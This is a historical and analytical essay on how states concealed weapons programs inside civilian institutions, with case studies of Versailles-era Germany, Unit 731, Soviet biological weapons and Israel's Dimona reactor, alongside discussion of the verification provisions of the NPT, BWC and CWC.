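# Hiding weapons programs inside civilian dual-use institutions

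## What it means to hide military work in a civilian institution

States have repeatedly hidden weapons work inside institutions that looked civilian, including vaccine institutes, research reactors, animal-feed plants, workshops and private companies. The practice relies on *dual-use* technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a laboratory seeking a cure for a disease may hold the microbe a weapons designer would want.

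The civilian institution used to hide military work may be fictitious or real. Around 1960, Israeli officials passed off the reactor under construction at Dimona as a textile plant, though the site made no textiles and anyone who got inside would have known the story was false. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat was a real civilian biotechnology organization that made medical products and had a biological weapons program running inside it. A visitor to one of its institutes might have watched genuine vaccine research all day and left without suspecting the weapons work.

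### Three degrees of cover

The crudest method is the false label, where the owner gives the site a *cover story* (a false account of what a site, body or purchase is for) and does nothing to make it true. This is easy to set up, since it takes only guards, a signboard and officials who give consistent answers. It also tends to fail suddenly, because a single visit or a good photograph can contradict it. The owner then needs a second story for people who no longer believe the first.

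An *embedded program* is secret military work carried on inside a body that also does real civilian work. Most of what outsiders see there is true, such as the papers staff publish and the products customers receive. The owner lies about only some of the rooms, people or output. To find the program, an outsider has to compare the facility's *declared purpose*, which is what the owner tells inspectors, suppliers or the public it is for, with what the facility has and does. One tool is the *material balance*, a check that what the owner acquired equals what was used, lost and left over. Another is the *indicator*, an observable fact that is more likely if a program is military than if it is civilian. Capacity far beyond anything the owner could sell is a better indicator than a guarded fence, since drug companies guard their plants too.

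At the far end is the openly civilian program that a state keeps convertible to military use. Its civilian label is accurate, and it may involve no secret work. It gives the state *latent capability*, meaning civilian technology, material and skill that would shorten the time needed to build a weapon. A state that deliberately keeps this capability as an option, without deciding to build a weapon, is *hedging*. Inspectors can account for every gram of material in such a program and still not know what the government intends to do with it, and the government may not have decided either.

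Programs do not always stay in one category. A hedging state can start a small secret project beside its declared one. It then has an embedded program to hide from its own officials who escort inspectors.

### Why states go to the trouble

Hiding a weapons program inside a working civilian institution is demanding. The civilian work requires money, buildings and scarce specialists, and everyone involved has to remember both the cover story and the truth without confusing them. States do it anyway for several reasons, the most obvious being treaty limits. A government may want its neighbours to stay bound by a ban that it is secretly evading, which is possible only if nobody finds out.

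States also hide military work in civilian institutions because a believable civilian program can get foreign supplies that a military one could not. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* lets parties send nuclear material and specialized equipment to states without nuclear weapons for peaceful purposes only if the material is subject to international inspection. It also commits parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how for peaceful uses. If the civilian program is not believable enough, a state can buy through a *front company*, a firm that trades as an ordinary business but that a state secretly owns or directs.

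A state may also hide weapons work because it fears a preventive attack. If its enemies can see it building a weapon, they have a reason to strike before it can deter them. Civilian cover is meant to hide the work until the weapon is ready. It may also put the work among buildings and people that an enemy would hesitate to bomb.

A civilian institution also helps a weapons program recruit specialists, some of whom would turn down the job if they knew it was weapons work. The institution can hire them for civilian research and tell only a few about the military purpose. The others may supply useful results for years without learning that the weapons program uses them.

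These motives can call for different kinds of cover. If a state mainly fears attack, it wants the site to go unnoticed, and a false label on a remote building may be enough. A state that needs imports and willing scientists needs an institution that outsiders know and trust.

### The rules that create the demand

Under Article II of the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them. Article IV protects their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the treaty does not forbid them to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. In return they accept *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.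 A convertible program can therefore stay legal for years, until the state withdraws, whereas secret work on building a weapon breaks the treaty while the state is still a member.

Safeguards are strongest on material that a state has declared. For the rest, inspectors rely heavily on the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives them more information and access to more places. In a 2026 statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union called such protocols "indispensable" for assurance about undeclared material and activities. The IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force on 30 June 2025, but a protocol often provides only partial assurance. For 2024, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states, but it could reach that conclusion only for declared material in 61 others with a protocol. It has not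 finished its wider evaluation of those 61 states and is not accusing them of violations. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have also struggled to agree on hard cases. Their May 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, as Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has 189 parties but no inspectorate to check compliance. Its first article, reproduced in *Biological Weapons*, a page from the UN regional disarmament centre UNRCPD, bans biological agents in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A party may therefore keep dangerous microbes for vaccine work, but it breaks the treaty if the types or quantities don't fit that purpose. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* overview, a party that suspects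 a violation can consult the other parties or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, where any permanent member can veto. Compliance and verification are among the seven subjects before a working group that is due to report to a review conference in 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session.

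The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but its ban too depends on purpose. Article II, in the OPCW's published text, counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds them in types and quantities that fit it. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the general purpose criterion. The drafters had little choice, since a list of banned substances would have shut down ordinary industry or missed chemicals developed later. But the same drum of chemical can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends, so anyone hiding a weapons program has an obvious reason to lie about its purpose. The clause about types and quantities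 gives inspectors something they can measure to check the declared purpose.

### Telling military from civilian, and what a look inside gives away

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a technology-based explanation for why states accepted inspectors in reactors but refused them for biology. It scores each technology on two dimensions.

The first is *distinguishability*, how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. They judge it by the technology's physical properties, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, how the owner deploys the finished product, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. Physical properties identify a battleship, which has heavy guns and armour, but not a dangerous microbe, which looks the same in a military or civilian laboratory. The second is *integration*, how widely the armed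 forces and the civilian economy use the technology. They judge this by its range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread.

Low distinguishability means that inspectors must see more before they can rule out cheating, and high integration means that they will learn about much else in the process. To confirm that a drone factory builds no armed drones, for example, an inspector must get close to the production line. From there, the inspector can also learn about the power systems of valuable commercial models and how many military drones of other kinds the country could produce in a war. A rival could use the commercial information to compete and the military information to pick targets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a tension between detection and disclosure. An agreement must provide enough information to catch violations, but not so much that compliance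 itself becomes dangerous.

The test of this idea covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution, from artillery, torpedoes and airships to lasers and cyber weapons. Some changed character over time, so the 24 technologies yield 29 episodes, which fall into the four combinations as follows.

| | Niche (few uses) | Widely used |
|---|---|---|
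| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, with no inspections or tightly limited ones. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear, chemical and early biological technology. Agreements in three, through inspections or a narrow ban. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. One agreement, the BWC. |

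Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" and expect AI to land in it. The only treaty there is the one without inspectors. They treat it as support for their theory because its verification problems were as bad as the theory predicts. That is reasonable up to a point, but a theory is rather hard to refute if both missing agreements and a weak agreement count in its favour.

Among technologies whose military and civilian versions are hard to distinguish, agreements emerged in three of six niche episodes and one of five widely used ones. These counts are weak evidence on their own because there are so few episodes that classifying one differently would change the comparison. Technologies that changed category provide better evidence. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space launches used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet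 missiles, so the United States asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. American analysts could now tell them apart from a distance. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles in the SALT accords.

Civilian spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons as space technology developed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no verification provisions, because American officials trusted their own intelligence to spot a weapon in orbit. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Satellites had meanwhile become part of navigation, surveillance and commerce. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite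 weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans could find no way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the disclosures from inspection could pose an unacceptable risk. The collapse of détente alone does not easily explain the failure, because the superpowers signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979, while the satellite talks of the same months were making no progress.

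Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are as hard to tell apart as those of any technology. A 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". But inspectors learn little from a nuclear plant about a country's tanks, aircraft or the rest of its economy. West German officials did worry in 1967 that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage in the nuclear field. They also saw that inspections would let the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

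When a technology is widely used, an honest state has good reasons to keep inspectors out, and a cheating state can give the same reasons. A refusal to allow inspections is therefore weak evidence of a hidden weapons program. It is stronger evidence in a niche field, where the state has fewer other things to protect.

Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology has a separate effect, all else being equal, and they accept that power and politics also matter. They concede that they cannot isolate this effect where victors imposed limits on a defeated enemy, as after the First World War. Their scores are limited to high or low and rest on the judgement of researchers who knew how each negotiation had ended. They also left out components and means of production. By their own rough coding, military and civilian versions of semiconductors and high-performance computers would be hard to distinguish,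 and both technologies would be widely used. But states had shown little interest in limiting them through arms control, so counting them as failures of arms control would have made the evidence for the theory look stronger than it was.

A larger gap for the study of concealment is that Vaynman and Volpe explain the shape of agreements, not whether members obey them. Their data cannot show what share of states cheat or how long an embedded program usually survives. No data set could establish that survival time with much confidence, because all of them omit the programs that nobody has found.

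## Evading disarmament through companies and research institutes, 1919–1945

Historians know an unusual amount about how Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles, because the Allies captured German naval and government records in 1945. The treaty capped the army at 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, chemical weapons and military aircraft. Article 205, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, entitled Allied inspectors to visit "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked, at German expense.

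Those rights stopped at the German border. Inside Germany, inspectors had to decide what counted as war material because the treaty did not define it. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US arms control agency, quote a British inspector, General Morgan, who wondered whether a field kitchen or a lorry qualified. His colleague General Bingham found the machinery for sporting rifles and military rifles "practically the same". German officers and companies exploited both weaknesses by moving forbidden work abroad and describing it as civilian at home.

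### A submarine office in The Hague

In July 1922 three German shipyards founded the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), a Dutch company whose name means "engineering office for shipbuilding". Krupp's naval design team from Kiel staffed it, and in 1925 the company moved its headquarters from Kiel to The Hague. IvS sold submarine designs to foreign navies, but the German navy subsidized it, mainly to keep German submarine designers in practice. According to *The Lohmann Affair*, a declassified CIA historical study, IvS kept in touch with naval headquarters through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz.

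The navy also wanted its designs built. In 1926 Captain Walther Lohmann, who managed the navy's secret money, and Captain Wilhelm Canaris, later head of German military intelligence, arranged for a yard in Cádiz to build an IvS submarine. The project trained German technicians and produced a prototype, which Turkey bought in 1935. Burns and Urquidi trace the German submarines U-25 and U-26 to the Cádiz boat, and U-1 to U-24 to smaller boats built in Finland from drawings made in the Netherlands. In 1932 the navy opened a submarine school disguised as an anti-submarine school, according to an outline of naval history in the Nuremberg transcript published by PHDN (1945).

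Some of this work may have been legal. Article 191 forbade Germany to build or acquire submarines "even for commercial purposes", but Burns and Urquidi think private firms could probably make forbidden weapons abroad without breaking the treaty, even if the military subsidised them. Admiral Erich Raeder, the navy's commander from 1928, still used this defence after the war. In an interrogation reproduced by PHDN, he said that the submarine work was done "not in Germany and not in the Navy", and attributed it to "a civil bureau" in Holland.

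### Tractors and commercial aircraft

At Nuremberg, Allied prosecutors charged that Krupp had begun producing tanks in 1926 under the guise of "agricultural tractors". That label might have hidden the work in an order book, but not from anyone who saw the vehicles. Burns and Urquidi date the return of tank manufacturing inside Germany to 1931, so the earlier work was probably limited to designs and prototypes. The army cooperated willingly. A Krupp memorandum found after the Second World War describes a January 1922 agreement between the firm and the defence ministry "jointly to circumvent" the treaty.

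Civil flying gave much better cover, because a country with airlines needs aircraft factories and pilots anyway. Lohmann used navy money to subsidize the manufacturers Heinkel, Dornier and Rohrbach. In 1926 he bought the Casper Aircraft Company to test "commercial" aircraft that closely resembled foreign fighters, bombers and reconnaissance planes. He also financed Severa, a flying company whose veteran pilots held tactical exercises with the fleet and taught about a dozen young naval officers a year to fly. Raeder described another way around the ban, in which young men spent a year learning to fly before they joined the navy, so that on paper the navy was not training them.

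### Factories and schools in the Soviet Union

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, at first tried to move forbidden production to the Soviet Union through private companies. The historian Ian Johnson writes in War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* that Seeckt's staff set aside "black funds", money hidden from the German government, to subsidize firms that took over Soviet factories as commercial concessions. The most important concession was a Junkers aircraft plant outside Moscow. The firms expected a profit, but most of the ventures failed.

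From the mid-1920s the two armies relied more on joint bases:

| Site | What the Germans did there |
|---|---|
| Lipetsk | Trained aircrew and tested prototypes from all seven German aircraft manufacturers. Nearly 1,000 Germans lived there over the years. |
| Kazan | Trained tank officers and tested designs by Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. that led to the Panzer I to IV. |
| Podosinki and Tomka | Experimented with chemical weapons and with treatments for gas casualties. |

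Distance and Soviet secrecy protected these bases, which had little civilian cover of their own. The companies that supplied the prototypes carried on ordinary business in Germany.

In December 1926, after heavy losses, the owner of Junkers leaked details of the Russian program to members of the Reichstag, the German parliament. The *Manchester Guardian* ran the story on 3 December, and the German government then lost a vote of confidence. Johnson describes that government as largely ignorant of the army's work, but Burns and Urquidi cite research showing that leading ministers in every cabinet of the 1920s knew at least the outline. Despite the leak, the Germans greatly expanded Lipetsk in 1927, and the joint bases operated until 1933, when Hitler no longer saw a need for them.

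### The Lohmann affair

Eight months later, the navy's secrets were nearly exposed because of a film company. Lohmann was a logistics officer whose superiors trusted him completely, and from early 1923 he controlled the navy's secret funds. According to the CIA study, the initial sum was $25 million or more, from sales of warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap. Smaller amounts followed, including about $2.5 million from money the Reichstag had approved during the French occupation of the Ruhr. Lohmann picked the only auditor, who had no authority to question what the funds were for. Most of the money went out through the Berliner Bankverein, a bank in which Lohmann bought a controlling interest in 1925.

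Walter Lohmann's aircraft and submarine projects were mostly sound. But by about 1926 money was running low, and he decided that profitable businesses could fund the secret projects. He backed a company that hoped to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice, and another that tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. His Berliner Bacon Company, which was bankrupt by mid-1927, aimed to take the British bacon market from the Danes, using refrigerated ships that could carry troops in a war.

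Lohmann's operation collapsed because of its investment in Phoebus, the third-largest film producer in Germany. He wanted Phoebus to make patriotic films, and he hoped to run spies from its offices in countries where Germany could not have a naval attaché. Between 1924 and 1927 he gave it more than $2.5 million, although its capital was only about $1 million. His superiors knew about only one of the five grants. He also arranged two loans by signing guarantees in the name of the state without telling them, but Phoebus kept losing money.

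Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, was following the film industry's troubles and began to suspect that Phoebus had official support. A director who had resigned in disgust told him about the guarantees, apparently out of spite. Wenkel checked the story and published it on 8 and 9 August 1927.

Wenkel had found the money but wrongly thought the navy was using it to strengthen the political right. His articles mentioned the Bankverein, whose connections could have exposed most of Lohmann's work, but nobody investigated them. The government put pressure on the newspaper, and the chancellor spoke to party leaders to keep them quiet. The defence minister and the head of the navy resigned. Lohmann was spared a court martial, partly because a trial might have revealed the treaty violations. In the Reichstag, only the Communist deputy Ernst Schneller raised those violations.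 He correctly said that Lohmann had been involved in building a submarine in Spain, but he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping as part of a capitalist plot against the Soviet Union, and hardly anyone listened.

After the affair, the secret rearmament that Lohmann had run privately became government policy, and the navy managed it better. The cabinet created a commission to approve secret military projects, and the navy put its hidden money under a budget officer who could not start projects himself. Spending on illegal work rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. The navy's own secret history, *The fight of the Navy against Versailles*, which Captain Schuessler compiled in 1937, has a chapter on the years from 1923 to the Lohmann case. In the transcript published by PHDN, the chapter's title refers to armament "behind the back of the Reich Government"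 and the legislature. For the years after 1928, an outline held by the Nuremberg Trials Project mentions only "the backs of the legislative bodies".

### What the inspectors found

Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, counts 33,381 inspections by the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, the main inspection body in Germany. The commission started late, after German units had disposed of many weapons. It never obtained reliable figures for what Germany had owned at the armistice, so it could not draw up a proper material balance.

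German liaison officers sometimes delayed visits or failed to turn up. The inspectors responded by paying informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of any hidden material they helped find. In one plant in Saxony, inspectors discovered 600 concealed gun barrels. At a factory in Wittenau, they found 113,000 rough castings for rifle barrels, according to a 1925 report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. As early as 1920, naval inspectors caught a German firm making submarine conning towers, supposedly for a Dutch customer. The Germans refused to show them the drawings.

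Converted factories were a harder problem because their civilian work was real. Bingham reported in 1924 that 6,920 of the nearly 7,000 factories inspected had complied with Allied demands, but he would not rule out that Germany could return them to weapons production in a war.

### Why governments did not act

By January 1925 a general inspection had established that Germany had rebuilt its forbidden General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits and had left many factories unconverted. In response, the Allies postponed their withdrawal from the northern Rhineland, but they disagreed about what to do next. France preferred to punish violations by occupying territory, while Britain favored negotiation and suspected that France wanted to cripple Germany. The Locarno treaties of December 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders, gave both countries a reason to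 avoid a quarrel. Morgan later described the commission's withdrawal as a concession made for Locarno. On 11 December 1926, eight days after the *Manchester Guardian* story, the Allies announced that the inspectors would leave at the end of January.

Marshal Foch, who headed the Allied military committee overseeing disarmament, declared that Germany had complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* said this was untrue and that Foch knew it, but argued that Germany had disarmed enough for France to be safe. The commission's final report, which War on the Rocks quotes, concluded that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". The Allies sent the report to the League of Nations in July 1927, and it was still in the League's archives when Anthony Eden answered a question about it in Parliament (Hansard, 1933). Parts of it reached the press that same week because a Belgian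 senator had pressed for publication, according to Papers Past's *Germany's Obligations*.

The Allies still learned a good deal after the inspectors left. Foch's committee read German newspapers and trade catalogues, where it found Rohrbach advertising military aircraft to be built at its Copenhagen branch. British officers noticed a section called "Generalstab" (general staff) in the defence ministry's telephone directory. But much of the British evidence came from secret sources, which ministers could not use as public proof, and the inspectors who might have supplied such proof had gone. British officials also hoped that a general disarmament treaty would legalize some of the German weapons and prevent a confrontation.

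Troop numbers help explain this inaction. In 1929 France had over 350,000 troops in Europe and Poland had over 250,000, while the German army's ordnance office doubted that it could equip 300,000 even in an emergency. Burns and Urquidi conclude that the evasions up to 1932 did little for Germany's military strength. Johnson pays more attention to the prototypes and the people trained to use them. He argues that Western leaders overlooked this technical progress and therefore badly underestimated Germany in the late 1930s. Technical progress seems the better measure of a program meant to prepare for later expansion, though in 1927 it was much harder to assess than troop numbers.

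### Medical cover in Japan and the Soviet Union

Medicine could hide biological weapons work much as civil aviation hid military flying. The Japanese army's Unit 731 was officially the Epidemic Prevention and Water Purification Department of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria. It did supply troops with vaccines and water filters, which gave it a reason to employ bacteriologists and keep dangerous microbes. At Pingfan, near Harbin, the unit also developed biological weapons and killed prisoners in experiments. Most estimates put the number of dead in the thousands. The unit also used a false cover story for its neighbours, who were told that the site was a lumber mill.

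No international inspectors had a right to enter Pingfan. In 1942 Chinese officials accused Japan of spreading plague, but foreign governments did little. Much of the detail emerged after Japan's defeat, when Soviet and American investigators questioned the unit's staff. In 1949, at Khabarovsk, the Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen for biological warfare. The United States gave immunity to Shirō Ishii, the army surgeon who founded the unit, and to his colleagues in return for their data.

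The Soviet Union had started its own biological weapons program in 1928 by secret decree. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the army ran it and that the civilian health commissariat, which had at least 35 research institutions, was ordered to help. In 1933 the army opened a Vaccine-Serum Laboratory at Vlasikha, outside Moscow, led by the head of microbiology at Moscow State University. Its stated purpose was to make vaccines and sera against common infections. Later that year, the army merged it with a secret police laboratory that studied highly infectious diseases. The combined institute became part of the weapons program and went through a series of bland names.

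Its vaccine research was real. In the late 1930s the deputy director, Abram Berlin, caught plague while working on a new vaccine, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died. An outsider who heard about the deaths could have attributed them to ordinary medical research.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but left states free to develop them, so the Soviet Union was not hiding a treaty violation. Zilinskas says Soviet leaders wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons. Marshal Voroshilov undermined this in 1938 by announcing that the country was "fully prepared" to use them in retaliation. Western intelligence still knew very little. German officers learned more after the 1941 invasion by questioning prisoners who had worked at military facilities, though some of what they heard was wrong. American forces captured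 two of these officers in 1945 and obtained their information.

### Inspections and leaks

Burns and Urquidi compared the Allied findings with captured documents and concluded that no significant evasion of the treaty's terms escaped the inspectors' notice between 1923 and 1927, though many details did. The German evidence therefore does not support the idea, which the Junkers and Lohmann scandals might suggest, that money troubles and disgruntled insiders expose hidden programs more often than inspectors do as a general rule. Burns and Urquidi caution, however, that treaty violators may not write everything down. They also list the Soviet collaboration among the operations that the inspectors failed to uncover in the early 1920s, so their favourable verdict fits the work inside Germany much better than the work abroad.

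Inspections and informants are also hard to separate neatly. The commission paid Germans for tips and kept some of its evidence secret to protect these informants. An informant could lead inspectors to a hidden store, and the inspectors could then confirm what was there.

Access explains the pattern better. Inspectors did well in German factories and barracks, which they had a right to enter. They had no right to enter Lipetsk, Pingfan or Vlasikha, and outsiders learned about those places mainly from insiders and prisoners. Even a leak might not reveal the weapons. Wenkel had a well-placed source and reported the Phoebus loans accurately, but his readers did not learn that the officer behind the loans was also paying for submarines.

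## Dimona and the textile plant story, 1957–1969

American scientists visited Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona, in the Negev desert, at least eight times between 1961 and 1969 but did not find the plant that made it a weapons site. Historians can follow the American side closely because Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's bomb, and William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, have published the declassified records. Israel's records of its deliberations about what to tell the Americans remain closed.

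### The agreement with France

In 1955 Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, asked Shimon Peres, the head of the defence ministry's staff, to find out how Israel could build the means to make nuclear explosives. Peres wanted a foreign supplier for the whole project. According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), Israel first asked the United States about a mid-sized reactor, but dropped the idea when the Americans insisted on strict controls. After the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against France and Israel during the Suez crisis of 1956, the French government, which was working towards its own bomb, agreed to help Israel do the same. In October 1957 Peres signed an agreement in Paris for a large reactor of the same general kind as the one that made plutonium for France at Marcoule.

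Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which the Dimona reactor needed. In return, Israel promised to use it peacefully and gave Norway the right to inspect. The United States supplied a much smaller research reactor at Soreq under Atoms for Peace, its program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Soreq was a civilian reactor, but Cohen and Burr describe it as camouflage for Dimona. An American who heard an Israeli scientist mention a reactor would probably think of Soreq.

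Israel mainly feared that the United States would press France and Norway to stop supplying the Dimona project. Cohen and Burr suggest that the project might not have survived if the Americans had found it even a year earlier. The secrecy did not hide a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not yet exist and which Israel has never joined.

### Textiles, metals and a new university

In January 1961 an American diplomat who had just left the embassy in Tel Aviv recorded what Israelis had told his colleagues about the construction site at Dimona. The list below roughly follows *A Catalogue of Replies Regarding the Reactor* (Williams, 1961), with Ben-Gurion's public statement added at the end.

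| Date | Who answered | What the site was supposed to be |
|---|---|---|
| October 1959 | Eliezer Preminger, a development official | A military installation |
| May 1960 | A finance official, probably Addy Cohen | A textile plant |
| August–September 1960 | A military liaison officer | A metallurgical research installation, and once a meteorological one |
| September 1960 | Addy Cohen | A textile plant |
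| November 1960 | Ernst Bergmann, chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission | Part of a research program and a new university |
| December 1960 | Ben-Gurion | A research reactor for peaceful purposes |

Williams thought Preminger's answer was the most honest one the embassy got. The American who received it apparently forgot about it.

Addy Cohen, who ran the finance ministry's foreign aid office, knew about the reactor and that it was secret. In September 1960 he was showing the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, development projects from a helicopter when someone asked about the big construction site. Cohen said it was a textile plant. In 2015, aged 87, he told Avner Cohen and William Burr that the question had caught him unprepared. He thought of his wife's relative, an architect who had designed textile plants at Dimona, and "ad libbed". "I can assure you that it was not planned," he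 said.

So the textile plant story seems to have been improvised, though the records complicate his account a little. In December 1960 he told American diplomats that he had said it "because that was our story at the time", which sounds like an agreed line, and the embassy also recorded textile answers from flights in February and May. Perhaps he made the story up on one of the earlier flights and then repeated it. After 55 years he could easily have merged several helicopter trips into one.

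The story contained some truth, since the town of Dimona did have a textile plant, but it could not explain the reactor's dome, which is clearly visible in photographs British and American attachés took in late 1960. The site was hardly a secret locally, either. JTA's *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor is Kept No Secret* (1960) described buses full of construction workers leaving Beersheba for the site every morning. People there reacted with "amazement and ridicule" to the news that anyone had called it a textile factory.

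The replacement stories fit better with what people could see. A metallurgical laboratory might plausibly need large buildings and guards. A research reactor also explained the dome, leaving only the reactor's purpose in dispute. But different Israelis were giving the textile and metallurgical answers during the same weeks, and the Americans could compare the two.

### How the Americans found out

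In late July 1960 an employee of American Machine and Foundry, the company that had installed the Soreq reactor, told embassy officials about a conversation with the director of an Israeli oil company. The director had said that French workers had been building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba for about two years. The embassy reported this on 2 August. The report took several weeks to reach the nuclear specialists in Washington, who drew up a list of questions. The State Department sent the questions to its embassies in October, marked as a routine priority.

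In August the American naval attaché unknowingly came close to finding the Dimona reactor. He heard about a reactor southwest of Beersheba, though Dimona is to the southeast, and asked to visit the reactor near Beit Eshel, the nearest town to the southwest on his map. The Israelis replied, truthfully, that Beit Eshel had no reactor.

In November the American atomic energy representative in Paris asked a member of the French atomic energy commission about the reactor. He "stated flatly" that his commission was not helping Israel build a power reactor. This was literally true, because Dimona was not designed to generate electricity. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* calls the answer a deliberate effort to mislead. Cohen and Burr are less certain in their later account, because so few people in the French commission knew about the agreement that he may not have known either.

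The best human source was Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan who was advising Israel on nuclear education. His hosts described the big site as an agricultural experiment station. But Gomberg noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects could use. Someone at the Weizmann Institute also mentioned plans to work with gram quantities of plutonium, which distressed Gomberg's guide. Gomberg told the American representative in Paris on 25 November that he had urgent information, and gave officials in Washington a full account on 1 December. He believed Israel was building a large reactor like the one at Marcoule, capable of making plutonium for weapons.

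A week later the intelligence agencies agreed on an estimate that weapons plutonium was "at least one major purpose" of the complex. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site* (1960) shows how its analysts reasoned. Bergmann had spoken of a research reactor of 10 to 20 megawatts, but the dome and the power lines leading to the site looked too big for one. The analysts compared four possible designs and thought the most likely was a 100-megawatt reactor, which they estimated would make about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year, compared with 4 for a research reactor. They acknowledged that much depended on whether a tall cylinder in the photographs was an exhaust stack or a water tank.

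The analysts also treated secrecy as evidence of a weapons purpose. Ben-Gurion explained the secrecy to Reid by saying that foreign suppliers wanted to stay anonymous because Arab states would boycott them. A civilian project might have needed secrecy for the same reason, so the power lines were a better indicator than secrecy.

On 9 December the secretary of state, Christian Herter, showed photographs of the site to the Israeli ambassador, who said he knew nothing about it. Congress received a secret briefing the same day, and the story soon reached the newspapers. On 16 December the French foreign minister admitted to Herter that France had helped to build a "replica" of the Marcoule plant. On 21 December Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that the reactor would have a capacity of 24 megawatts and would serve industry, agriculture, health and science. The history site Bunk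 quotes him as saying it was "intended exclusively for peaceful purposes". Three days later he talked to Reid about the Negev's need for electricity, but when Reid asked whether the reactor would produce any, Ben-Gurion said no.

### The signs they had missed

The American agencies then investigated why it had taken them so long. The U.S. Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Postmortem* (1961) blamed poor communication and analysis more than a lack of evidence. The agencies had missed several chances:

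- In April 1958 Bergmann told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed that he meant Soreq, and believed him when he played down the cooperation with France. The State Department filed the report under general research instead of nuclear energy, where a specialist would have looked.
- In June 1959 Norway told an American official about the heavy water sale, though not how much it had sold. The memorandum never got past the middle levels of the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. The CIA found out separately in 1960.
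- In mid-1959 a secret source mentioned the site in the Negev. Analysts discounted the tip because other information in the same item was false.

The committee thought that Washington could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier. None of these failures required much skill from Israel. Bergmann's remark even revealed part of the secret, and his colleagues considered him careless about secrecy.

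### The plant under the ground

Admitting to the reactor was less damaging to Israel than it might seem, because a reactor alone cannot supply a bomb. The plutonium forms inside the uranium fuel, and someone has to separate it chemically before it can be used in a weapon. Many countries have had peaceful reasons to build a research reactor, but a large, hidden separation plant is much harder to explain in a country with no nuclear power stations.

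Israel was building a reprocessing plant six storeys underground at Dimona. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, call it "a secret within a secret", because very few of the people who knew about the French agreement also knew about the plant. A French company, Saint-Gobain, supplied it under a separate contract. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), the company kept working after President de Gaulle officially ended his government's part in the project in 1960, and finished the plant around 1965. Francis Perrin, France's high commissioner for atomic energy at the time, confirmed the plant's existence in 1986, after the former Dimona technician Mordechai Vanunu had described it to a newspaper.

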